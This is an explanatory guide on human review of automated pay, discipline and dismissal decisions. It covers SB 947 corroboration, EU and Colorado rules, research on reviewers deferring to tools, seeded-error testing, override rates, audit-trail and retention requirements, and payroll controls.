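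The Platform Work Directive has the strongest protection against pressure to agree with the system. Article 10 requires that the people who oversee automated systems have the competence, training and authority to override decisions, and it bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise mistreating them for doing that job. Colorado's August draft was similar, and barred upper management from steering the reviewer's decision. The AI Act offers reviewers only "necessary support".

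A bonus for closing files quickly, or a monthly chart that ranks reviewers by how often they disagree with the tool, can pressure them to agree with it even if management never gives an instruction. Someone whose job depends on the tool's success, such as the manager who bought it, is a poor choice of reviewer because they face similar pressure.

### Corroboration under SB 947

Besides banning sole reliance, SB 947 will require employers to corroborate any dismissal or disciplinary decision that relies primarily on a system's output, whether or not the employee complains. According to the statute's text on CalMatters, the duty works as follows:

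1. The employer must direct a human to corroborate the decision. That person may use the data that the system collected or used to produce the output, or other relevant information, including supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews. Interviews may take in relevant online customer reviews.
2. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use the output for the decision.
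4. If the output is corroborated and the employer goes ahead, it must tell the employee in writing, when it announces the decision, that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output.

The weak point in the first step is the word "or", which lets a reviewer use only the data behind the tool's output. If a faulty sensor recorded a warehouse worker as idle, the raw data will match the output because they contain the same mistake. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), written before the governor signed the bill, tells employers that a reviewer will need to go through evaluations, personnel files, work product, peer reviews and interviews. That is good practice, but the statute makes those sources optional.

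The second step has a related weakness. The employer loses the use of the output if the reviewer finds an error, so it may benefit from a reviewer who checks very little. The burden of proof limits this. Once someone has shown that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must demonstrate either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it complied with the law.

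That clause has a drafting flaw. It refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", but "deactivation" is left over from earlier drafts, and the rest of the act uses "termination". An employer could therefore argue that the burden does not shift in an ordinary dismissal. National Law Review reads the clause as covering dismissals, which fits the act's purpose, but a court may have to settle the question.

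The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, but lawsuits by public prosecutors are a larger risk because prosecutors may seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. National Law Review also predicts that employees will try to bring claims under California's Private Attorneys General Act, which lets workers sue over breaches of the Labor Code on behalf of themselves and their colleagues.

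Under SB 947, employers in California can still generally dismiss people without cause. The law bars relying on uncorroborated output, not the dismissal itself, so an employer whose reviewer rejects a fraud flag may still dismiss the worker on other evidence.

### Three ways to organise the review

Most review processes use one of three designs. The table compares them for dismissal and discipline.

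| Design | How it works | Strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each output | A person sees every recommendation with its score and accepts or rejects it | Every affected worker has a named decision-maker | The reviewer starts from the tool's answer and looks for reasons to agree, especially when there are many files |
| Review exceptions | The system acts on routine cases, and people examine those that are severe, unusual or uncertain | Reviewers have more time for difficult files | Confident mistakes never reach a person, because the tool or its settings decide what counts as an exception |
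| Decide before seeing the output | The reviewer records a view from the evidence, then compares it with the output | Produces a judgment that the tool's answer did not shape | It costs more, and reviewers may give in to the tool when the two disagree |

For dismissals, the second design is unlawful in some places if the system acts alone on the routine cases. SB 947 forbids relying solely on the system even for a mild disciplinary step such as an automatic written warning, and the Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide on account restrictions. An employer can still use the system to choose which cases people review, as long as unreviewed cases lead to no penalty. But who comes under suspicion then depends on the system. If it flags night-shift workers more often, their misconduct will come to light more often, even when each review is fair.

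The first design can satisfy all these laws and suits a small number of flags with good documents attached. It fails when the reviewer sees only the recommendation. Uber's process, as the company described it, was a version of this design. Having a second approver did not fix it, because the judges could not see what either person had contributed.

Having reviewers record a decision before they see the score has the same advantage for dismissals as in the bonus round, and the extra work is usually small compared with the harm of a wrong dismissal. The main weakness is that reviewers may still defer to the score when they compare it with their own view. An employer can reduce this risk by requiring reviewers who change a recorded view to name the new fact about the worker, not just a high score, that justified the change.

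Many employers will combine the designs, using blind review for dismissals and approval of each output for minor warnings. With any of these designs, an employer has to test whether reviewers catch errors.

### One fraud flag, two dismissal files

Suppose a home-care agency in California uses software that compares carers' phone locations with the visits they log. In September 2027 it flags one carer. According to the software, she left nine visits in August at least 25 minutes early but logged the full hour each time. It gives her a fraud score of 91 out of 100 and recommends dismissing her.

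In the file that would pass SB 947, a compliance officer sends the nine visits to a manager at another branch, without the score or the recommendation. The manager reads the care notes, gets the electronic lock records for six of the homes and calls the clients in the other three. She also interviews the carer, who says that her phone loses its signal in two of the buildings. The lock records for those two buildings show that the carer left 31 and 28 minutes early. The other four lock records and the three clients also support the flag. The personnel file contains a written warning from March for the same conduct.

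The manager considers a final warning, explains why she thinks it is not enough, and records her decision before opening the software's recommendation. The file shows about three hours of work over four days, and the agency dismisses the carer with the required notice.

SB 947 does not require the interview, the hidden score or a manager from another branch. These steps help because the agency may have to prove that it complied, and because a source outside the software confirms each of the nine visits. The agency might even argue that it did not rely primarily on the software, but the statute does not define "primarily", so sending the notice anyway is safer.

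In the file that would fail as a human review, the carer's own branch manager opens the dashboard and sees the score, the list of visits and a map the software has drawn from her phone's location. He types "Reviewed, data supports recommendation" and approves the dismissal four minutes after opening the file. The carer receives a notice stating that a human corroborated the output.

The manager checked the score only against the map, and both count as output under SB 947, which defines a system's output as any information, data, scores, recommendations or conclusions that it generates. If he had opened the raw location records, he would have had an arguable defence, because the statute allows reviewers to rely on the data behind the output. But he still could not have told a lost signal from an early departure.

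The result changes if the first manager's lock records show that the carer stayed for the full hour at two of the nine visits. The output is then inaccurate, and the agency may not use it, even though it was right about the other seven. The agency could still dismiss her over those seven, which the lock records and the clients confirm. But it would have to show that it had set the flag aside, most clearly by giving the evidence on the seven visits to a new decision-maker who has never seen the score.

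## Testing whether reviewers catch the tool's errors

The laws described so far assume that a competent person with enough time and authority will improve a tool's decisions. Experiments only partly support this assumption. Most of them are about recruitment, where researchers can compare thousands of similar choices, and few are about pay or dismissal.

### Recruiters who work with a ranking tool

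The largest field study comes from Jobindex, Denmark's biggest job portal, where recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. Since 2023, a tool has first shown them 100 recommended candidates, whom they are free to ignore. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) analyses 58,765 vacancies over 27 months. Recruiters looked at the list for 37,070 vacancies and ignored it for the other 21,695. The study divides the rate at which women were chosen by the rate for men, so 1 means equal rates.

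| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| The tool's top picks, if Jobindex had contacted them automatically | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who ignored the list and searched for themselves | 0.813 |
| Recruiters choosing from the tool's list | 0.791 |
| The same recruiters' own searches after looking at the list | 0.876 |
| Both of the last two together | 0.854 |

Recruiters corrected part of the tool's imbalance when they chose from its list, but the result was still slightly less balanced than when they ignored the tool. The overall gain came from their later searches. A reviewer who can only accept or reject the names on a screen cannot reach the people the tool left out.

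Recruiters chose when to consult the list, partly based on the vacancy's industry and how hard it looked, so the vacancies where they consulted it may differ from the others. The tool's own top picks were a little more balanced in those vacancies (0.710) than across all vacancies, which suggests that they do differ. The study also measures balance rather than accuracy, because Jobindex does not learn whom the companies hire. Unlike most reviewers of job applications, its recruiters saw no names or photographs.

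For *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington and Indiana University recruited 575 people in the United States through an online panel. They analysed 1,526 screening rounds from the 528 people whose data were usable. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés for one job and pick three people to interview. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified. Two of these appeared to be white, based on their names and club memberships, and the other two appeared to belong to one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic). Each participant saw the same other group in every round. Anyone who picked three of these four candidates therefore had to choose more people from one group than the other.

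For the better-paid jobs, participants favoured the white candidates about half the time when they had no advice or balanced advice. They favoured them 90 percent of the time when a simulated tool recommended only the white candidates, and favoured the other candidates 91 percent of the time when it recommended only those. When the tool's bias was milder, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly. Even participants who later rated the advice as poor had shifted their choices towards it.

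Those figures probably overstate how far a professional would follow a bad recommendation. Participants earned a flat fee, and because the candidates were equally good, following the tool never led to a worse hire. The résumés also contained no evidence against the recommendation. The bias appeared only in the pattern of recommendations across sets of candidates, so a reviewer who saw one set of five could not have known about it.

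*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), a study by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested 1,411 people who work in personnel or banking in Germany and Italy. Each participant chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a task, which in the hiring version was adding up as many sums as they could in five minutes. Participants earned more if an applicant they chose had done well. A third of them had no advice, a third had advice from a "generic" tool that used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, and a third had advice from a "fair" tool that ignored both. The researchers told participants which tool they had and warned users of the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

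Participants followed the two tools equally often, and their oversight did not prevent the generic one from discriminating. The fair tool reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of applicants they already preferred. In a conference summary of the experiment, Gaudeul and colleagues reported that participants followed the advice 55 percent of the time. Choosing between two applicants at random would match a tool's advice about half the time, so these professionals followed the advice far less often than the online panel did, and they still did not remove the bias. The EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded in the Commission's own summary that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

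The payment scheme may explain some of this. The generic tool predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (91 percent against 85 percent in the hiring version), so participants who followed it could expect to earn more. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness when the two conflicted.

In one field experiment, advice from a tool made human judgments fairer. Avery and co-authors report in a CESifo working paper that evaluators rated female applicants lower than men until they saw the applicants' AI scores, which closed the gap. The evaluators moved towards the tool, as fair-minded participants did in the Washington experiment, where the tool was biased. Moving towards the tool helps only if its judgments are better than the reviewer's.

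None of these experiments tested the kind of error reviewers are most useful for catching, which is one caused by a fact missing from the tool's data. Gaudeul and colleagues deliberately gave the tool and the participants the same information about each applicant. The payroll clerk's 1.5 percent raise was wrong because the tool had no information about her parental leave, which her manager could have looked up. A reviewer who checks information the tool lacks may do much better than these results suggest.

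### Pay and performance ratings

Direct evidence on pay is scarce. Chiplunkar and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias and the Effects of Gender-Blind Wage Suggestions*, registered a field trial of algorithmic wage suggestions on a job platform, but it ended after a one-month pilot because the partner company's priorities had changed. The evidence on discipline comes from small studies that use invented cases.

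The nearest substitute is a study of performance ratings, which often determine bonuses. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys asked 242 experienced managers to evaluate a hypothetical employee with the help of an algorithm that scored the employee's customer relationships. UNSW BusinessThink's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?* reports that about 60 percent of managers used the algorithm when it recommended a high rating and about 42 percent when it recommended a low one. Managers' reluctance to use the low ratings was associated with worry about damaging their relationship with the employee and had little to do with any flaw they saw in the algorithm.

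Letting managers adjust the final score did not change this. Letting them change the weights inside the calculation raised use of the low rating to 63 percent, because they felt they understood how the algorithm reached it. The study measured acceptance and the employee was fictional, so it does not settle whether those managers were right. But it gives an employer a reason to distrust its own statistics, because managers who override only the low scores will leave every inflated score in place.

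### What several hundred other experiments add

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in which people worked with AI, most of which predate today's chatbots. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a measure of how widely scores spread. But they did worse, by 0.23 standard deviations, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, notes that this shortfall disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, and that it arose mainly in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains.

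The relative skill of people and AI made the largest difference. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives the 2024 figures. When people were better than the AI, the two together beat either alone by 0.46, and when the AI was better, the two together fell short of the AI alone by 0.54. The paper also reports that doctors who used GPT-4 scored 76 percent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74 percent, and the model alone scored 92 percent. The doctors with GPT-4 made little use of its better answers, which is the opposite mistake from copying a tool.

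Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since repeated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, combining 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in their earlier set. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70 percent of people without it. The combination again did worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.18 to 0.52), though only 171 of the results allow this comparison.

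AI agents searched for the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers made only small spot checks. The experiments also differ so much that the average predicts little about any one workplace. Still, the pattern has now held across a change of technology. If managers decide better with a tool than without it, employers cannot conclude, as is common, that the managers' review improves on the tool.

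*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) cites a 2018 study of 15 service-sector firms that used a job test in hiring. The study found that managers who more often made exceptions to the test's recommendations tended to end up with worse hires. The review cautions that this does not mean less human discretion is better everywhere.

### Why reviewers defer, and what changes it

Automation bias can take two forms. A reviewer may act on a wrong output, such as a false fraud flag, or may miss a problem because the tool raised no alarm. The second form is easier to overlook in employment, because a reviewer has no reason to open the file when a payroll tool underpays someone without flagging anything.

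Time pressure makes both more likely. At Jobindex, the candidates whom recruiters had considered long enough to contact were more balanced than those they had only viewed (0.813 against 0.687 when recruiters searched alone), and the company tells recruiters to spend less time per vacancy in busy periods. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check the answers one by one and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had more success when they focused on borderline marks or on answers where the AI was likely to be weak. The workshops did not measure how many errors people caught.

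Seeing the tool's output before forming a view also matters, though the evidence is indirect. The Washington participants were even-handed in the first round, when they had no advice, and then adopted the tool's preferences in later rounds. This supports having reviewers record their view before they open the recommendation. The experiment did not test whether people keep to a recorded view once they see that the tool disagrees.

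The evidence for training is weaker than the laws suggest. In the Washington study, neither hiring experience nor knowledge of AI in hiring predicted who would resist the biased advice. Participants who took a test of unconscious racial associations before the résumé task chose candidates who ran against stereotype about 13 percent more often, but the individual comparisons were not statistically significant. The European professionals received an explicit warning about the generic tool but still followed that tool as often as the fair one. They later asked for guidance on when to override the tools.

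Explanations can help or hinder reviewers. Vaccaro and colleagues found that working with an AI produced larger gains over working alone when the AI explained its output. But in a hiring experiment that paid participants for good decisions, showing the AI's reasoning increased their trust in it and led them to use less of what only they knew (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, 2025). A persuasive explanation of why a worker's output fell can discourage a manager from asking whether the worker was on leave.

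A better tool can make reviewers less careful. Kaya and Bogers cite experiments by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did better with a lower-quality AI than with a good one, a pattern he called "falling asleep at the wheel". A reviewer who has approved two hundred correct raises in a row may come to see checking as a waste of time.

Few studies have tested the effect of holding reviewers accountable in employment settings. The effect plausibly depends on whether reviewers must answer only for departing from the tool or for all wrong decisions, including those where they followed the tool.

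### Does a weak reviewer make things worse?

Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that these policies can do harm. They assume that people can oversee algorithms, but Green found no good evidence that people generally can. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, present the reviewer as the safeguard, and let the reviewer take the blame when the algorithm fails. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes Green's statement that these policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government".

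Green wrote about governments, but employers face the same temptation. In the clerk's case, the approval record names her manager but not the vendor whose tool treated leave as low output, or the director who bought the tool and gave the manager forty raises to approve at once. Employers also gain goodwill by having a person make the final decision. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical hiring processes. People were 29 percentage points more likely to pick a process if a human decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. This effect was larger than that of a right to appeal, an opt-out or a bias audit. Applicants cannot easily find out whether the person they are promised ever changes the outcome.

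The main reply to Green is that oversight works under specific conditions. According to Sarah Sterz and colleagues, as summarised by Faas and colleagues, an overseer is effective if and only if they have the means to intervene, know enough to recognise a risk, are in control of their own conduct (not exhausted, for example), and intend to do the job properly.

These conditions fit the experiments fairly well. The Washington participants could choose freely but had only four minutes and no way to see the pattern. The European professionals had power and had been warned, but they were paid more for following the more accurate, biased tool, so their intentions did not fit the task.

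The four conditions can explain any result afterwards. For example, if reviewers miss errors, someone can always say that they knew too little or cared too little. The list is therefore useful only if an employer checks each condition in advance and then measures whether reviewers catch errors.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) builds that measurement into its definition: oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe. The framework, which came out of a 2025 research seminar, describes three levels of ambition: taking over when a system fails, catching its errors, and achieving more together than either person or system would alone. The meta-analyses suggest that the third is rare in decision tasks, but employment law mostly needs only error-catching, which is less demanding. The framework also separates people who check single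 outputs from those who watch performance over many decisions, and only the second group could have seen the bias in the Washington experiment. It is still a proposal, and the paper lists the conditions for effective oversight among the things that researchers do not yet understand.

Green's critique holds against any rule that treats a reviewer's presence as proof that oversight works. It is too strong if it means that reviewers never help, since the Jobindex recruiters did improve on the tool's list. Green proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works before adopting an algorithm, and Gaube and colleagues' definition calls for much the same evidence. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine, written while the AI Act was still a proposal, called for mandatory tests of human oversight. Article 14 as passed lists what overseers must be able to do but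 does not set a minimum share of errors they must catch.

### Reading an override rate

The easiest measure to collect is the override rate, the share of outputs that reviewers change. In the bonus round described earlier, managers changed 16 of 400 proposals, or 4 percent. Even if exactly 4 percent of the tool's proposals were wrong, the managers may have changed 16 correct ones and missed all 16 wrong ones.

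The override rate becomes informative when an employer breaks it down by manager, by the direction of the changes and by the group they favour. A manager who has changed nothing in 500 decisions, while colleagues with similar staff change 5 percent, may not be reading the files. Overrides that nearly always raise a rating suggest the leniency that Lin, Cheng and Humphreys found. Overrides that favour one group need checking for discrimination. Humphreys advises organisations to monitor for such selective overriding. A target rate is a bad idea because reviewers can meet it by changing outputs at random.

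### Planting known errors

A seeded-error test measures what the override rate cannot. The employer puts known wrong outputs among real ones and counts how many the reviewers catch. A sound test for pay or dismissal would run roughly as follows:

1. Take closed cases in which a thorough second check has established the right answer, and change the names and other identifying details.
2. Alter the output in some cases to copy mistakes that the tool really makes, such as counting approved leave as absence or reading an old pay grade. Leave the output correct in the others.
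3. Put these cases into the reviewers' ordinary queue, with the usual screen and deadlines, and block them from reaching payroll or any worker.
4. Record whether the reviewer changed the output, what the new decision was, how long it took and which documents the reviewer opened.
5. Afterwards, mark the planted cases in the log so that nobody mistakes them for real decisions.

Reviewers should know that the employer runs such tests but not which files are part of them. Some of the cases should come without the tool's output, to show how reviewers decide unaided. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* recommends these blind baselines, along with measuring decision time, the correction rate and the severity of the errors.

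Small tests measure the catch rate imprecisely. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 36 to 81 percent. The same rate with 200 planted errors would narrow the interval to roughly 53 to 67 percent. An employer can reach 200 in a year by planting a few errors a week and pooling the results of all reviewers. Twenty errors are far too few to rank reviewers, and disciplining someone over them would shift blame in the way Green described.

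A test also overstates how well reviewers catch errors if the planted mistakes are easier to spot than real ones, or so numerous that reviewers become suspicious. Employers should take the mistakes from past complaints and corrections rather than invent them.

### Whether the review removes more errors than it adds

A catch rate does not count the correct outputs that reviewers wrongly change. Suppose a tool makes 5,000 decisions and gets 6 percent of them wrong, which is 300 errors. Reviewers who catch 60 percent of the errors correct 180 and miss 120. If they also wrongly change 3 percent of the 4,700 correct outputs, they add 141 errors. This leaves 261 wrong decisions after review, only 39 fewer than before.

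Reviewers in this example made 321 changes, an override rate of 6.4 percent. A manager who knew only that the tool is wrong 6 percent of the time would think the review was almost perfect, although 141 of those changes were mistakes.

With these numbers, review reduces wrong decisions only if reviewers catch at least 47 percent of the tool's errors. The interval from the 20-case test includes rates well below that, and at 36 percent the review would leave 333 wrong decisions, more than the tool made alone. The table keeps the reviewers the same and changes only the tool.

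| Tool's error rate | Wrong before review | Errors missed | Errors added | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 100 | 40 | 147 | 187 |
| 6 percent | 300 | 120 | 141 | 261 |
| 12 percent | 600 | 240 | 132 | 372 |

When reviewers are equally skilled, their review removes more than a third of a poor tool's errors but nearly doubles a good tool's errors. This explains the finding that humans and AI together perform worse than the AI alone when the AI outperforms the human.

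To use the method, an employer needs the tool's real error rate. A seeded test cannot show this, because the employer chose how many errors to plant. The employer can estimate the rate by having a careful second person decide a random sample of real cases from the original documents. If the tool got 12 of 200 wrong, the estimated rate is 6 percent, with an interval of about 3 to 10 percent. Errors that reviewers add are easier to find than errors they miss, because every added error is among the 321 outputs they changed, which a colleague can check. The 120 missed errors are somewhere among the 4,679 outputs that reviewers accepted.

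Checking reviewers' changes may also be the quickest way to reduce errors. Raising the catch rate from 60 to 80 percent would remove another 60 errors. Cutting wrong changes from 3 to 1 percent, for instance by requiring reviewers to cite a document for every override, would remove 94. The employer should also ask for a document when reviewers accept an output, so that accepting does not become the easier choice, and then test again.

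The totals count every error equally, although some do much more harm than others. A bonus that a lenient manager wrongly raises by $200 costs the firm a little money, while a false fraud flag that nobody catches gets a worker fired. An employer should therefore count wrongful dismissals separately from misconduct that went unpunished, and may reasonably keep a review that prevents wrongful dismissals even if it lets more misconduct go unpunished. It should repeat the test whenever the vendor substantially updates the tool, since reviewers who improved on the old version's decisions can make the new version's worse.

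## Keeping an audit trail for payroll and employee records

An employer can test its reviewers this way only if it has kept a record of what the tool proposed, what the reviewer opened and the final outcome. A labour inspector, an auditor or a worker's lawyer needs the same record, and should be able to follow it without asking anyone involved. Payroll is well suited to this because each decision produces a figure that someone else can recompute.

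### What to store

Suppose a warehouse promotes a worker and raises her pay from $20 to $22 an hour. A tool reads the promotion letter and proposes a change to her employee record, and a personnel officer approves it. The raise should begin on 1 March, but the tool takes the date of the letter, 15 March, as the starting date. The worker loses $2 an hour for two weeks of 40 hours, or $160, and complains in April. An outsider could work out what happened from this record:

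| Field | Entry in this case |
|---|---|
| Input data and source | Promotion letter dated 15 March, copied as the tool received it on 16 March; current rate of $20 from the personnel database |
| System version and settings | Version 4.2; human approval required for every pay change |
| Output | $22.00 an hour from 15 March |
| Reviewer | Personnel officer, under his own login, with authority over pay changes |
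| Evidence seen | Page 1 of the letter, open for 40 seconds; page 2, which gives the starting date, never opened |
| Reasons | "Rate matches the letter" |
| Final action | New rate in the payroll from 16 March; first payment on 26 March |
| Later corrections | 9 April: starting date moved to 1 March and $160 paid, with a second officer's approval; original entry kept |

With only the output and the approval, an outsider would know that the date was wrong but not whether the letter, the tool or a later edit caused the error. The evidence field shows that the officer compared the rate but never reached the page with the date, so the employer should put the starting date, and the sentence it came from, on the approval screen.

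The employer should store a copy of the tool's input, not just a link to the source, because the source may change. If someone has since corrected the personnel database, the tool's mistake would look inexplicable. Pay records also need two dates for every change: when it takes effect and when somebody entered it. Without both, nobody can tell a late entry from a backdated one.

The log needs separate fields for the AI's output and the final action, even when they match. If the approved figure overwrites the proposed one, the employer loses the evidence of every override and can't calculate its override rate. Corrections should add a new entry and leave the old one in place. The people who run the payroll should not be able to edit the log.

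The source field has to record where personal data originally came from, not just who last supplied it. Under the August draft of Colorado's rules, an employer answering a worker's request for information would have had to name each source of personal data, and the Colorado Department of Law counted the original source behind any data broker as one of them. An employer that had recorded only "background-check vendor" could not have named that original source.

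The same draft contains the most detailed list that any of these regimes has produced for recording a human review. When someone requests a review after an adverse outcome, the employer would keep:

- the reviewer's identity, authority and relevant training
- the times of the review
- the primary evidence available to the reviewer, including what the worker sent in
- the reviewer's access to the tool's intended use, limits, inputs and principal factors
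- whether the reviewer approved, modified or overrode the output, with a written justification

SIFMA (2026), the trade association of the American securities industry, asked the department to accept existing business records as sufficient. This is reasonable for names, times and training, which most companies already hold, but less so for the evidence and the justification. An ordinary payroll approval log records a name and a time, and Uber lost in Amsterdam because it could show little more than that.

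The EU's AI Act does not list specific items that employment tools must log. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically over their lifetime. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, the logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help vendors and employers monitor the system. Only certain biometric systems have to log specific items, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match. A vendor of performance-scoring software could therefore argue that logging starts, errors and updates is enough to comply, even though an employer could not learn from that log why a worker's score fell.

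An employer that wants more from its vendor must put it in the contract. The vendor usually holds the version history and intermediate scores, while the employer holds the approvals and payments, so the two sets of records need a shared case number. Before signing, the employer should also test an export by asking someone from another department to reconstruct one past decision from the files alone.

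### How long to keep it

| Rule | Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 12 | Automatic logs that the vendor must build into a high-risk system | None given; the system must be able to log throughout its life |
| AI Act, Article 19 | Logs under the vendor's control | Six months |
| AI Act, Article 26(6) | Logs under the employer's control | Six months |
| California civil rights regulations | Employment records, including automated-decision data | Four years |
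| SB 26-189 (Colorado), employers | Records reasonably necessary to show compliance | Three years after the decision |
| SB 26-189 (Colorado), vendors | Version identifiers, changelogs, documentation and notices of material updates | Three years after the vendor creates the record |
| Fair Labor Standards Act (US) | Payroll records | Three years |
| Fair Labor Standards Act (US) | Time cards, wage-rate tables, records of additions and deductions | Two years |
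| Federal equal-employment rules (US), private employers | Personnel records, including those on pay, hiring, promotion and dismissal | One year from the record or the decision, whichever is later; longer once someone files a charge |

The three AI Act duties begin on 2 December 2027, along with the other high-risk rules. They will probably affect payroll less than the tools around it, because the Act usually doesn't cover conventional payroll programs that apply fixed rules. Articles 19 and 26(6) cover only the logs that the vendor or the employer controls. The compliance guide *Record Keeping* notes that other laws may require longer storage than the six months in Article 26(6).

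The six-month minimum for keeping logs is short for an employment dispute. The Amsterdam appeal court ruled against Uber about two years after the lower court's decision, and the drivers had lost their accounts before that. An employer that deleted its logs after six months would have had no logs from that time to show the appeal judges.

California's retention period is the longest in the table. Employers there must keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). In *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues (2025) found the final regulations less burdensome than the first draft but still counted recordkeeping among the new duties.

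Colorado gives employers some choice about which records to keep. Under state law, an employer's records "may include" version identifiers and changelogs, whereas a vendor's records include them. Argento, Gordon and Wang (2026), in *Colorado Amends its Artificial Intelligence Law, Substantially Reducing Obligations on Employers*, expect that employers will most likely also need the notice they gave before using the tool, proof of how they delivered it, the notice of the adverse outcome and any records of how they made the decision. Each violation can cost up to $20,000, but only the attorney general can sue, and the office must first allow 60 days to fix any violation it considers curable.

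Under the US Fair Labor Standards Act, workers can normally claim two years of unpaid wages, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully. Federal rules let employers discard time cards after two years, so an employer that does this may face a claim for the third year with payroll totals but no time cards to support them. In *Anderson v. Mt. Clemens Pottery* (1946), the Supreme Court held that if an employer's records are inadequate, workers may prove their hours by reasonable inference, and the employer must then produce evidence against it.

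Equal-employment rules have a similar gap. Since the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009, each paycheck that reflects a discriminatory pay decision counts as a new violation. A biased raise in 2027 can therefore support a claim in 2032, although the one-year rule would let the employer delete its record of the reasons in 2028. An employer with workers in several states would do better to keep records of a pay decision for four years after the last paycheck it affected.

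### Where data protection law limits storage

Article 5 of the GDPR, by contrast, requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary for its purpose. It does not set a fixed period. Article 19 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs "unless provided otherwise" in EU or national law, such as data protection law. California's privacy statute also forbids businesses to keep personal information for longer than is reasonably necessary for the purpose they disclosed.

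A legal duty to keep a record is normally reason enough to keep it. The GDPR's right to erasure does not apply where an organisation needs the data to meet a legal obligation or defend a legal claim. The employer still has to justify each field, and the possibility of needing the data later is a weak reason to keep everything forever.

Employers can resolve most of the conflict between keeping evidence and limiting personal data by setting a separate retention period for each field. They can keep the pay figure, its inputs, the system version and the reasons for as long as someone could bring a claim. They can delete a minute-by-minute trace of the reviewer's screen much sooner, once they have reduced it to a list of the documents opened and the total time. That trace is personal data about the reviewer, who may fairly ask whether the employer is using it to check decisions or to measure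 how fast they work.

Sensitive facts often need only a short entry. A payroll record has to include the dates of an approved leave so that the absence does not lower a bonus, but the diagnosis can stay in the medical file, under its own access rules. Free-text fields need the same care, because a manager who types "off again with her back" as the reason for an absence puts health data into the payroll log.

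Audit trails are harder to keep when software reads whole mailboxes or folders. If a tool searches a personnel inbox for one bank form and stores everything it read, the log will contain letters about dozens of other people. The employer can instead store only the form, the search terms and the identifiers of the other messages. But once a message is deleted from the mailbox, nobody will be able to check what the tool read in it.

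### The older controls on payroll

Accountants dealt with unreliable payrolls long before AI, and their main tool is separation of duties. The person who can add an employee or raise a pay rate should not also be able to release payments, because they could invent a worker and collect the wages. In a larger firm, the personnel department maintains the records, the payroll office calculates pay, a manager approves it, the treasury sends the money and somebody else compares the bank statement with the payroll. In a firm too small to divide the work this way, the owner can read the list of payments before they go out.

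Changes to bank details should have the same separation of duties as changes in pay. A common fraud begins with an email that appears to come from an employee and asks the payroll office to send the next salary to a new account. The usual defence is to call the employee on a number already on file and have a second person approve the change.

These controls leave good evidence of who did what, but they don't catch a wrong amount if the right people approved it, as with the payroll clerk's raise.

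Many employers buy payroll as a service, and their auditors cannot inspect the vendor's computers. The auditors rely instead on a service-organisation report (a SOC 1 report in the United States), in which an independent accountant examines the vendor's controls that affect its customers' accounts. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often six to twelve months, so it is more useful to an employer that depends on the vendor all year.

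An employer reading such a report should check which controls the vendor expects its customers to carry out, such as reading the payroll register before each payment. If nobody at the employer carries them out, the vendor's clean report proves little. The employer should also check whether the report covers subcontractors' controls. A report may leave these out, so a vendor that adds another company's language model could have a clean report that does not cover the model.

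A clean SOC 1 report does not show that workers received the right pay, because a $130,000 error is immaterial to the accounts of a company with $2 billion in revenue.

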